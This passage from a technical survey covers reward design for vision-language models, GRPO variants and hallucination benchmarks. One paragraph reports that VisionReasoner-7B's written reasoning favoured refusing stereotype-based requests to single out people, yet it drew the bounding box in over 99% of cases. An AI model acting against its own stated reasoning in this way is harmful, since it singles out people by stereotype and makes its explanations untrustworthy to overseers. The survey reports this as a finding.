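| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement comes from the answer reward, and the description reward adds less than two points. Some of the gain from the answer reward may come from practice with the answer format. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 25.5% on MMMU, about what guessing would give on a test with four choices per question. The description reward helped MiMo-VL-7B more, and much of that gain came from a test of estimating numbers and quantities.

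It's less clear that the description reward makes models look at the image. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how often a model answered correctly after giving a description that didn't contain enough information to reach the answer. They report that the description reward reduced this "language shortcut rate" from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, the unweighted mean of the seven benchmark rates is 8.7% with or without the reward, and the rate rose on three of the seven. The published averages may weight the benchmarks by size.

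Tests of spatial reasoning provide better evidence. On OmniSpatial, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 31.1% with only the answer reward and 44.2% with both rewards. MiMo-VL-7B improved less, from 40.4% to 42.7%. On ViLP, which Li and colleagues use to test for language shortcuts, the description reward added about one point for each model. They caution that reinforcement learning can raise mathematics scores by changing how the language model answers, without improving vision.

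### Skill, values and manner

One objection to all these rewards is that tasks with checkable answers mostly train skill. A model can draw accurate boxes and still be evasive, unpleasant or willing to help with something harmful. Vision-R1's subtitle calls it an alignment method, but Zhan and colleagues tested it on localisation and factual questions and did not measure safety, tone or hallucination in free-form descriptions.

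Shayegani and colleagues' results show that a model can be skilled at a task without applying its values to it. VisionReasoner-7B learned to locate objects through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate coordinates. When asked to single out people based on a stereotype, it refused 86.1% of the time in text but 0.6% of the time when asked for a box. Its written reasoning supported refusing in 64.5% of the box requests, yet it drew a box in more than 99% of them. Rewards for accurate boxes are not the only possible cause, since all five models refused less often with boxes than in text.

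One could reply that users want answers faithful to the image, which checkable tasks train models to give. Deng and colleagues' experiments partly support this. When they replaced the images in their conversations with human-written descriptions, 14 of the 16 models gave safe advice more often, one by 30.6 points. Much of the unsafe advice therefore came from failing to notice or use something in the image, and better perception could prevent it. But the two Qwen3-VL-8B models still gave safe advice less than 10% of the time with the descriptions, so perception was not their main problem.

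Training on a narrow skill may also improve answers more broadly. After Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B to count objects, its score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 46.5 to 58.2. They think the model had learned to interpret images better. Its scores on other general benchmarks changed much less, with MM-Vet up 3.3 points and most of the rest changing by no more than a point, so the LLaVA-Bench gain is weak evidence until it is repeated.

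Many requests also have no single correct answer to check against. A program can verify that a picture contains three motorcycles, but a description of the picture may contain thirty claims, and few images come with a list of everything true about them. Advice and creative writing are even harder to check. For these, it remains easier to imitate good answers, as OmniAlign-V does, or to compare answers with each other.

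Some values can be turned into rules if the training data has suitable labels. *SafeGRPO* (2025) trains models on a dataset that labels the safety of parts of each input. The model states its own safety judgements, and GRPO rewards it for using the required structure, matching the labels and then behaving accordingly. This requires no preference model, but someone still has to decide what counts as unsafe. In Deng and colleagues' tests, SafeGRPO raised the share of conversations with safe advice from 2.9% to 4.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and lowered it from 6.2% to 5.1% on the Thinking version. Each change amounts to two or three conversations out of 195.

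## Adapting reinforcement learning to difficulty and to the image

Reinforcement learning doesn't need preference pairs when a program can check the answers. But standard GRPO, like standard DPO, treats all training data the same way. It applies the same formula to every question regardless of difficulty, and gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether or not the token depends on the image. Researchers have since adapted GRPO to account for both difficulty and dependence on the image. Most of their experiments use mathematics problems with diagrams, because the answers are easy to check.

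### What a group of eight answers can teach

Suppose a model answers "Is anyone riding the motorcycle?" eight times, and each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If $\mu$ is the share of right answers, GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}}$$

The table also shows what the advantages would be if GRPO subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation.

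| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO, each right answer | GRPO, each wrong answer | No division, each right answer | No division, each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one gets +0.38. The model learns nothing when all the answers get the same reward, which can also happen under Vision-R1's tightened criteria.

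Lopsided and identical rewards are both common. In *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) checked 512 questions at each of seven points over 60 training steps. For 36% to 42% of the questions, all eight answers received the same reward. Of the rest, 36% to 44% had rewards split seven to one. As the model improved, the number of questions with seven right answers out of eight doubled from 41 to 82.

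Li and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups too much influence. This is clearly true for a single answer, as the −2.65 shows, but less so for a whole group. *DIVA-GRPO* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly a group moves the model if all right answers have the same average effect, and all wrong ones likewise. The strength is proportional to $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is highest when the group is evenly split. A group with seven right answers moves the model 66% as much as an evenly split one, compared with 44% without the division. The division therefore favours lopsided groups, but evenly split ones still teach the model most.

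### Sharing a standard deviation: Durian

Li and colleagues' method, Durian, divides by the standard deviation computed over many questions of similar difficulty. They reject the simplest remedy, leaving out the division, because they think it discards useful distinctions between answers. Like DAMA, which has several of the same authors, Durian measures difficulty from both the data and the model.

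The data measure is the visual complexity of the image. Durian takes the vectors that the vision encoder produces for the image's patches and computes their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together. Each eigenvalue of this matrix gives the amount of variation along one direction. Durian divides the eigenvalues by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and calculates their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

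Entropy should be low for an image of a bare triangle, where a few directions account for most of the variation, and high for one of a crowded street. In each batch, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy forms one group, the middle half a second, and the quarter with the highest entropy a third.

Durian's model-based measure of difficulty is the model's confidence in its answers. Durian adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, averages the totals over the eight answers to each question, and groups the questions by the result. The printed formula does not divide each total by the number of tokens, so a long answer counts as less confident than a short one even if the model is equally sure of every token.

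Each question keeps its own mean but uses the standard deviation of all the rewards in its group, $\mathcal{R}_g$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(\mathcal{R}_g)}$$

The final advantage is a weighted sum of the ordinary GRPO advantage, the advantage from the image groups and the advantage from the confidence groups.

Suppose a group has three questions with eight answers each, of which seven, four and one are right. Half of the 24 answers are right, so the shared standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantage of the one wrong answer to the first question shrinks from −2.65 to −1.75. But dividing every reward in a group by the same number leaves the balance between its questions the same as with no division. Within a group, Durian's new terms therefore amount to removing the division, the remedy that Li and colleagues reject.

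The method also has less effect the better its difficulty measures are. If every question in a group had the same number of right answers, the shared standard deviation would equal each question's own, and the advantages would not change. Li and colleagues did not test random groups or one standard deviation for the whole batch, either of which would show whether measuring difficulty helps at all.

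To check whether the measures predict mistakes, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the model's wrong answers into perceptual and reasoning errors. On WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, high-entropy images accounted for 45% of the perceptual errors, medium-entropy images for 31% and low-entropy images for 24%. If half the images were in the medium group, as in training, that group had the lowest perceptual error rate, whereas a measure of difficulty should give the low-entropy group the lowest rate. Confidence predicted mistakes better, with the least confident tenth of questions accounting for 13.4% of the reasoning errors and the most confident tenth for 4.2%.

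Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,100 geometry problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks and HallusionBench. Its average score was 53.3% before training, 56.9% after GRPO and 59.2% with Durian. The paper's main reported improvement, 11.3%, is relative to the model before this training. NoisyRollout, an earlier method that adds noise to training images, also reached 59.2% with the same amount of data.

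They also added Durian to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and skips groups with identical rewards, among other changes. The reported average rose from 57.3% to 59.3%. However, 59.3% matches the average obtained by taking each benchmark's best score across seven settings of Durian's weights. The best single setting averages 58.8%, so the gain is closer to 1.5 points than 2.

### Changing the question: DIVA-GRPO

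Durian doesn't help when all eight answers are right, because the numerator is still zero. DIVA-GRPO, by Gao and colleagues, makes easy questions harder and hard questions easier so that the answers differ more often.

Each question has a difficulty score $D$ from 1 to 9, starting at 5. After each round, DIVA-GRPO updates it from $\alpha$, the share of right answers:

$$D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{old}} + 4\,(0.5 - \alpha)$$

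and keeps the result between 1 and 9. Two rounds with only right answers take a question from 5 to 1.

The score determines which variants of the question the model receives. For an easy question, DIVA-GRPO blurs or rotates the image, adds noise, or moves the question text into the image. For a question of medium difficulty, it rewords the question. For a hard question, it provides one to three steps of the solution as a hint. GPT-o3 wrote the rewordings and hints before training began. Qwen-plus judged 98.8% of 1,000 sampled question variants consistent with the originals.

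DIVA-GRPO then calculates two advantages for each answer, one relative to answers to the same variant and one relative to answers to all variants of the question. Suppose all eight answers to the original motorcycle question are right, but only four of eight are right when the photograph is noisy. Of the 16 answers, 12 are right, so across all variants each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The eight answers to the original question, which had no effect on their own, now contribute to training, but they all get the same advantage regardless of how good their reasoning is.

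DIVA-GRPO also gives right answers more weight, and wrong answers less, on variants that are harder than the question's average, and does the reverse on easier ones. It then scales down advantages that come from small differences in reward. Many training programs give 0.1 for the correct format and the rest of the reward for the correct answer. If one answer in a group of failures gets 0.1 for its format, GRPO gives it the same advantage as it would give a fully correct answer among those failures. DIVA-GRPO multiplies the advantages by the range of rewards in the group, so the formatted failure counts for about a tenth as much.

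On 5,000 training problems, the full method averaged 66.1% over three benchmarks, compared with 60.2% for GRPO. Without the variants, the average fell to 61.6%, so they account for most of the gain. Rescaling by the range of rewards by itself raised GRPO to 62.2%. The benefit of difficulty weighting is less certain. Removing it lowered the benchmark average by 2.1 points, but peak validation accuracy differed by only 0.5 points across the weighting strengths that Gao and colleagues tried.

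DIVA-GRPO also improved newer models more than GRPO did. On MMK12, a test of school mathematics and science, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.0% before training, 74.3% after GRPO and 78.5% after DIVA-GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 58.9%, 70.9% and 73.4%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same number of sampled answers, DIVA-GRPO matched GRPO's best result 1.76 times as fast, even counting the time needed to write the variants.

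Some of this gain may come from GPT-o3's hints, which GRPO didn't have. But hints from the weaker Qwen-plus gave nearly the same result (69.8%, against 70.2% with GPT-o3), and training Qwen2.5-VL-7B directly to imitate GPT-o3's reasoning lowered its average over six benchmarks from 46.2% to 44.2%. The harder variants also risk encouraging guessing, because the original answer still earns the reward when noise hides the detail needed to answer the question.

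### Selecting examples in advance

A less compute-intensive way to avoid groups with identical rewards is to choose suitable questions before training. *Revisiting the Data Sampling in Multimodal Post-training from a Difficulty-Distinguish View* (Qi, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways of sorting questions.

Progressive masking hides a growing share of the image's pixels, from none to 90% in steps of ten points, and has the model answer ten times at each level. Difficulty is measured by the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 10%. An example is hard if this happens with at most 40% of the pixels hidden, and easy if accuracy holds up until at least 70% are hidden. If the model fails on the full image, the example is "unsolved". In the motorcycle photograph, a small number on the licence plate would become unreadable early, while the model could still answer "What vehicle is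 this?" under heavy masking. The full procedure takes up to 100 answers per example, many more than the eight in a GRPO group.

Attention balance uses the model's attention weights to divide the attention from the answer's tokens to the image by their attention to the text, and averages this ratio over layers and tokens. Examples with a ratio between 0.4 and 1.6 count as hard, on the theory that the model needs both sources. Those with a ratio below 0.1 or above 1.9 count as easy because one source dominates. Wrongly answered examples again count as unsolved.

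Qi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the medium and hard examples. They compared this with eight two-stage versions, which used SFT on one part of the data and GRPO on the other. The table shows results for the visual reasoning data, sorted by masking. The last row shows the best result from the eight versions on each benchmark.

| Training data and method | Examples | MathVista | MM-Vet | OCRBench | HallusionBench | MMMU |
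|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, GRPO | 27,133 | 53.4 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 44.0 |
| Unsolved, GRPO | 19,406 | 67.2 | 50.2 | 78.7 | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| Medium and hard, GRPO | 2,679 | 68.3 | 48.3 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 54.7 |
| Random, GRPO | 2,679 | 68.2 | 53.3 | 77.3 | 68.3 | 54.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2,679 | 67.7 | 42.7 | 75.1 | 69.1 | 50.9 |

Across both ways of sorting, both types of data and six benchmarks, GRPO alone on the selected examples beat all eight versions that used SFT followed by GRPO in 19 of 24 comparisons. Qi and colleagues think SFT teaches the model to copy the surface form of reasoning. GRPO also had more data in the version without SFT, since the two-stage versions used some of the examples for SFT.

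The case for selecting by difficulty is much weaker. Random examples did about as well as selected ones, within 1.4 points on every benchmark except MM-Vet. On MM-Vet, the selected examples did better by up to 5 points in three cases and worse by 5 points in the fourth. Training on the unsolved examples also worked, although in theory the model should learn little from them. Training on all the data caused a large drop on MathVista, but training on a random sample of it did not, so the data's mix of difficulty is unlikely to be the cause. Training may also have added little on MathVista, since Gao and colleagues report a score of 68.2% for the untrained model.

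Difficulty can also determine how long a model should reason. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *ARES* that right answers to easy problems had fewer stretches of high uncertainty than wrong ones, while right answers to hard problems had more. Their method penalises wrong answers for exploring too much on easy problems or too little on hard ones. It measures "too much" against the average for problems of the same difficulty. The printed formula, however, sets the penalty's strength by subtracting this average from itself, which gives zero. The code presumably uses an average from earlier batches.

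### Which tokens depend on the image

All of these methods still give every token in an answer the same advantage, although, as with SFT, only some of the tokens depend on the image. Visual dependence measures how much each one does. At each position, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image:

$$S_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

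Suppose the model is choosing the next word after "A motorcycle is". With the photograph, it gives "parked" a probability of 0.8 and "moving" 0.1. Without the photograph, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. If all other words are counted as one option, $S_t$ is 0.86. $S_t$ is zero at the word "is" if the probabilities there are the same with and without the photograph. The mDPO family of methods also compares images, but across whole answers.

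In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers to diagram problems depended on the image. Most tokens scored close to zero. Numbers, geometric terms, verbs and adjectives scored higher on average than other words, as did words that GPT-5 judged impossible to infer without the image. In image captions, words for objects in the image scored higher than words for invented objects.

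Their method, PGPO, uses these scores to redistribute each answer's credit. It takes $\log(1+S_t)$, which limits the influence of extreme values, and rescales the results within each answer to a score $I_t$ between 0 and 1. The weight of a token is then

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} I_t/0.4 & \text{if } I_t < 0.4 \\[2pt] 1 + 2\,(I_t-0.4)/0.6 & \text{if } I_t \ge 0.4 \end{cases}$$

Finally, PGPO rescales the weights to average one over the answer, and multiplies the answer's advantage by them. With made-up scores for the four words of "A motorcycle is parked":

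| Token | Score | Weight | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| motorcycle | 0.7 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| is | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| parked | 1.0 | 3.00 | 2.29 |

If the whole answer has an advantage of +1, "parked" gets +2.29 and "is" gets +0.19. If the model reads the image correctly but later makes an arithmetic mistake, the advantage is negative, and the correct word "parked" gets one of the largest penalties. PGPO relies on such cases averaging out over many answers.

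Ye and colleagues trained two models on 39,000 problems, with DAPO as the base algorithm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 36.0% before training, 52.7% after DAPO and 54.7% after PGPO. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.3%, 43.8% and 46.0%. The 18.7% improvement in the abstract is the gain in percentage points over the untrained models, and about two of those points come from PGPO's redistribution of credit. The larger model's accuracy also collapsed late in training with DAPO but not with PGPO, and its 52.7% score comes from before the collapse.

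PGPO's benefit depends on its settings. On MathVerse, a test of reading mathematical diagrams, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 58.8% with DAPO and 62.1% with PGPO, but raising PGPO's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score to 56.1%. Reducing the weight of tokens that don't depend on the image helped more (60.3%) than increasing the weight of those that do (59.0%) when the two changes were tested separately.

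### Why training on visual tokens alone can fail

If visual tokens matter most, one might train only on them. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, tried this with GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the same kind of geometry data as Durian. They ranked tokens by how much each one's log-probability changed when they removed the image, and trained only on the top share. In a parallel experiment, they trained only on the tokens where the model was most uncertain, which they take to be decision points in the reasoning.

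| Tokens used in training | MathVerse (%) | Average over five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.2 | 53.3 |
| 30% most dependent on the image | 44.9 | 54.3 |
| 30% most uncertain | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| All (GRPO) | 50.8 | 57.2 |
| Both 30% sets, with visual tokens at half weight | 53.0 | 58.6 |

Training on visual tokens alone left the MathVerse score below its starting point at every share of tokens that Lu and colleagues tried, from 20% to 80%. They suggest that the model stays grounded in the image but doesn't learn to make better decisions at the uncertain points. That would explain a small gain, but not a loss. The updates to visual tokens must have made other parts of the reasoning worse, which is possible because all tokens share the same model weights.

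Their ranking may also be partly responsible, because it uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. In the example above, the photograph raises the probability of "parked" from 0.2 to 0.8, a change of 1.39 in log-probability. It lowers the probability of "moving" from 0.6 to 0.1, a change of 1.79. If the model writes the false word "moving", this measure ranks it as more dependent on the image than the true word "parked".

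Lu and colleagues' method, Token-Reweighting, trains on both visual and uncertain tokens and ignores the rest. Its average score fell below plain GRPO's when visual tokens had either a tenth or one and a half times the weight of uncertain ones.

Training mainly on visual tokens sometimes works, however. Ye and colleagues also tested VPPO, an earlier method that they describe as an all-or-nothing gradient filter aimed at visually dependent tokens. It averaged 54.1% on the 7-billion-parameter model, above DAPO and close to PGPO. VPPO used a dataset almost 20 times as large and a different base algorithm, either of which could explain the difference. PGPO is less drastic because tokens with moderate scores keep part of their weight.

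### Dependence is not the same as correct use

Visual dependence shows where the image changes the model's prediction, but not whether the model has read the image correctly. $S_t$ depends only on the probabilities at a position, so it is 0.86 in the example whether the model then writes "parked" or "moving". A model that misreads a bus number can depend on the image as much as one that reads it correctly.

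*Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Zhang and Liao sampled 128 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to each of 100 questions and compared visual dependence with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measured visual dependence by masking 60% of the image instead of removing it. In right answers, entropy fell as visual dependence rose, which suggests that looking at the image made the model more certain of what to write. In wrong answers, entropy stayed high even where visual dependence was high. Question difficulty may explain part of this contrast, since hard questions produce both more wrong answers and more uncertainty.

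They then compared tokens in wrong answers with the same tokens in right answers to the same question. About 7.6% were extreme outliers in their combination of dependence and entropy. Three annotators examined 200 of these and classed 68.5% as errors of perception, 18.8% as errors of reasoning and 3.7% as harmless. These figures don't show how the annotators would have classed ordinary tokens from the same wrong answers, and some of those tokens must also contain the mistake.

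Their method, TPAE, turns the comparison into a penalty. For each distinct token in the right answers to a question, it fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to that token's dependence and entropy. It then measures how far each occurrence $z$ of the token lies from the centre, as a Mahalanobis distance $M(z)$, which counts in standard deviations and allows for the correlation between the two quantities. The new advantage is

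$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{GRPO}} + \sigma\big(\min(0,\; 3.03 - M(z))\big) - 0.5$$

There is no penalty up to a distance of 3.03, which covers 99% of the fitted distribution. The penalty is 0.22 at a distance of 4 and cannot exceed 0.5. The formula penalizes unusual tokens even when all the answers are right and GRPO's own advantage is zero.

If a token never appears in a right answer, TPAE has no reference to compare it with and leaves its advantage unchanged. For example, if only wrong answers about the motorcycle contain the word "rider", TPAE adds no penalty to that word, even though it is the hallucination. GRPO still gives the wrong answer as a whole a negative advantage.

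| Model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO with TPAE (%) | DAPO (%) | DAPO with TPAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 58.3 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 61.4 |

These scores are averages over seven benchmarks. TPAE improved on the base algorithm in every case, by 2.3 to 3.8 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DAPO and TPAE also beat VPPO's 47.6%. Changing the threshold had little effect. With a threshold distance of 2.45 or 3.26 instead of 3.03, GRPO with TPAE scored 47.0% and 47.3%, respectively, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. PGPO was much more sensitive to its threshold, perhaps because it changes the weight of almost every token, while TPAE leaves most advantages unchanged.

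### The cost of a second pass

PGPO, Token-Reweighting and TPAE all have to run the model again on each finished answer, with the image removed or masked. This takes much less time than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues found that DAPO took 25.4 hours and PGPO 28.1, an increase of 10.6%. When they gave DAPO the same extra time, its average rose only from 43.8% to 43.9%, compared with PGPO's 46.0%. On that evidence, the second pass is worth the extra time, at least for short answers about single images.

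### Video and sound

DeepVideo-R1 (2025) adapts GRPO to difficulty for video. According to Gao and colleagues, it adjusts the difficulty of the input so that groups with identical rewards regain an advantage, and it replaces GRPO's objective with a regression loss, which fits the model to numerical targets. They object that the method still provides too few rewards to learn from on the most extreme questions.

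The token-level measures could in principle be used for video or sound by removing frames or a recording instead of an image. The extra computation would depend on how the input is removed. A pass without any frames is shorter than the original, but a pass with masked frames, as in TPAE, is just as long, and a video can take up far more tokens than a photograph. Durian's entropy would need more change because it describes the complexity of one picture and ignores the order of events.

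## Benchmarks and what they can show

Free-form descriptions are harder to check than bounding boxes or mathematics answers. Most of the evidence on hallucination comes from three tests: Object HalBench, AMBER and MMHal-Bench. Papers usually add POPE and a few tests of general ability.

### Counting invented objects

Object HalBench and part of AMBER use the CHAIR metric, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). The usual metrics at the time compared captions with human-written ones and often failed to penalize invented objects. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model's caption included a bench that wasn't there but scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard similarity metric, while another model's correct caption scored 0.54.

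CHAIR has two versions, one for objects and one for captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The faulty caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1.

CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object that annotators outlined in COCO photographs, and uses a list of synonyms to match words to them. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or any of the human-written captions mentions it. Both sources have gaps, since annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave things out. Rohrbach and colleagues found that relying on either source alone made models appear to hallucinate more than they did.

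Object HalBench applies CHAIR to long descriptions. In the version that *RLHF-V* (2023) describes, a model receives 300 COCO images and eight differently worded requests for a detailed description. *RLHF-V* divides the number of descriptions with a hallucinated object by the number that mention at least one COCO object. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), which uses a GPT-based program to extract the objects, also reports the share of all descriptions that contain a hallucinated object. If 60 of 300 descriptions contain one and 20 mention no COCO object, the first rate is 21.4% and the second is 20.0%.

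Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a larger test with 1,004 images and 337 kinds of object. The prompt is always "Describe this image." A program picks out the nouns, so scoring needs no language model. If $R$ is the set of objects in the description and $A$ the set that annotators listed for the image, then

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}$$

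AMBER also measures the share of descriptions that contain at least one invented object, and the share of mentioned objects that annotators had predicted a model might invent.

Suppose the annotators of the motorcycle photograph listed a motorcycle, a street, a kerb, a building and a tree. Only the motorcycle belongs to one of COCO's 80 object categories.

| Caption | Invented objects, COCO list | Invented objects, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
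|---|---|---|---|
| "A man is riding a motorcycle down a street past a tree." | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| "A motorcycle is parked at the kerb with nobody on it." | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| "This is a quiet outdoor scene." | no objects mentioned | no objects mentioned | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The first caption covers the most objects but gets the main fact wrong. Both metrics detect the error only because "man" is a noun. If a man were standing beside the motorcycle, "riding" would still be false, but both metrics would count the caption as free of hallucination. AMBER checks actions and other attributes only through its yes/no questions.

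The benchmarks also average differently, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. Suppose one description mentions two objects and another mentions ten, and one object in each is invented. Object HalBench pools all the mentions and gets 2 of 12, or 17%. AMBER averages the two descriptions' rates, 50% and 10%, and gets 30%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AMBER's program makes mistakes. It can mistake the colour orange for the fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as an invented object. Their annotators may also have missed less common objects.

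### Yes/no questions

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a picture, and "yes" is correct for half of them. The absent objects come in three sets: random objects, objects that are common across the dataset, and "adversarial" objects, which often appear in other pictures alongside the objects that are present.

Scores on such questions depend heavily on how often a model answers "yes". In Sun and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-7B answered "yes" to 83% of the adversarial questions and got 62.7% right. After fine-tuning on better data, it answered "yes" to 50% and got 80.2% right. Some of that gain may come from a weaker bias toward "yes" rather than from more accurate recognition of what is in the images.

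AMBER has 14,216 yes/no questions about which objects are present, what they are like and whether they touch. All 4,924 questions about presence ask about absent objects, so their correct answer is always "no". The accuracy, precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report imply that "no" is correct for about 66% of all the questions.

The correct answer to about 66% of AMBER's yes-or-no questions is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would reach 66% accuracy, not far below LLaVA-1.5's 72.0%. On AMBER's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the "no" answers, the same program would get about 80%, higher than LLaVA-1.5's 74.7%. Wang and colleagues include accuracy so that models can't score well just by saying "no", but it offers limited protection. Training that makes a model more inclined to answer "no" can raise its AMBER accuracy without improving its vision, which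 may account for part of DAMA's nine-point gain.

Familiar scenes also make the questions easier. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) adds counterfactual images, which break the usual associations between objects, and models score lower on it than on POPE. HallusionBench has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions (*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, 2026).

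### Open questions and model judges

MMHal-Bench covers more kinds of error than the object tests. Its 96 questions fall into eight categories of 12, including counting, spatial relations and things that aren't in the picture. Sun and colleagues chose questions that made one model, LLaVA-13B, hallucinate, and found that other models failed on them too.

The judge, GPT-4, receives a list of the image's contents, a human-written answer and the model's answer, but not the image itself. It may therefore mistake a true detail for a hallucination if the detail appears in neither the list nor the human answer, although its instructions state that the human answer may be incomplete.

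Sun and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people 94% of the time on whether answers from LLaVA-13B and IDEFICS-80B contained a hallucination. But by the judge's count, these models hallucinated in 84% and 61% of their answers, so a judge that always reported a hallucination would have agreed with people around 70% of the time. If the judge is as likely to miss a hallucination as to report a false one, its errors only shrink the differences between models, and a true gap of 10 points would look like one of about 9. A bias towards a particular style would be worse because it could create a gap where none exists.

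The MMHal-Bench score combines accuracy with informativeness. Sun and colleagues' full RLHF method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score, but the share of its answers containing a hallucination rose from 67% to 68%. The answers apparently became more informative without becoming more accurate.

*Seeing is Believing* (2025) provides data for checking automated judges on newer models. Its benchmark, R²-HalBench, has 3,000 object descriptions by 18 models. Three people checked each description against the image and sorted the errors into wrong objects, attributes and relations.

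Tests of general answer quality rely on judges too. *HALC* (2024) describes LLaVA-Bench as 24 images with questions that call for conversation, detailed description or reasoning. GPT-4 rates each answer relative to one that text-only GPT-4 wrote from a description of the image, so a score can exceed 100. Another version of LLaVA-Bench has 90 questions about 30 COCO images, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable. MM-Vet has about 200 open questions, which GPT-4 grades against reference answers. SEED-Bench and GQA don't need a judge because their answers are multiple-choice or very short.

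MM-AlignBench, released with OmniAlign-V, tests something closer to what alignment originally meant for text models. Its 252 open-ended questions often require background knowledge, such as how a building's features reflect the culture of its region. A judge compares each answer with a reference model's answer, and these comparisons produce a win rate and a reward from −100 to +100.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B won 23.8% of comparisons, with a reward of −46.2, and Qwen2-VL-7B won 44.4%. InternVL2-8B won 31.3%, rising to 40.1% after a form of preference training. These are large differences between models of similar size, and an object-counting test would not reveal them. But a judge that compares long answers may also favour length or confident writing, so an answer could win even if it misdescribes the image.

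### One model, several scores

Papers often report different scores for the same model before further training. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, reported MMHal-Bench scores include 1.95, 2.01, 2.11 and 2.19. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.54 with random sampling and 1.49 with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once and picks the most probable. The 96 questions are always the same, so the differences must come from how the model generated its answers, which version of GPT-4 judged them, or other details of the evaluation. Sun and colleagues' own paper lists 1.3 in one table and 1.55 in another for what appears to be the same LLaVA model.

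On Object HalBench, papers largely agree on the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contain a hallucination (52% to 56%), but they put the share of object mentions that are invented at 15.9%, 25.2% or 28.8%. A method that lowered the second rate from 28.8% to 15.9% in one paper would only have reached the starting point reported in another.

Since the rates per description are so close, the cause is probably how papers count repeated mentions. Suppose a description mentions the motorcycle four times and an invented man once. The man is one of five mentions, or 20%, but one of two distinct objects, or 50%. Using different programs to extract objects could have a similar effect.

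Other papers apply CHAIR to their own selection of images. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), for example, uses 500 random COCO images and allows descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Its results look like Object HalBench results but come from a different test.

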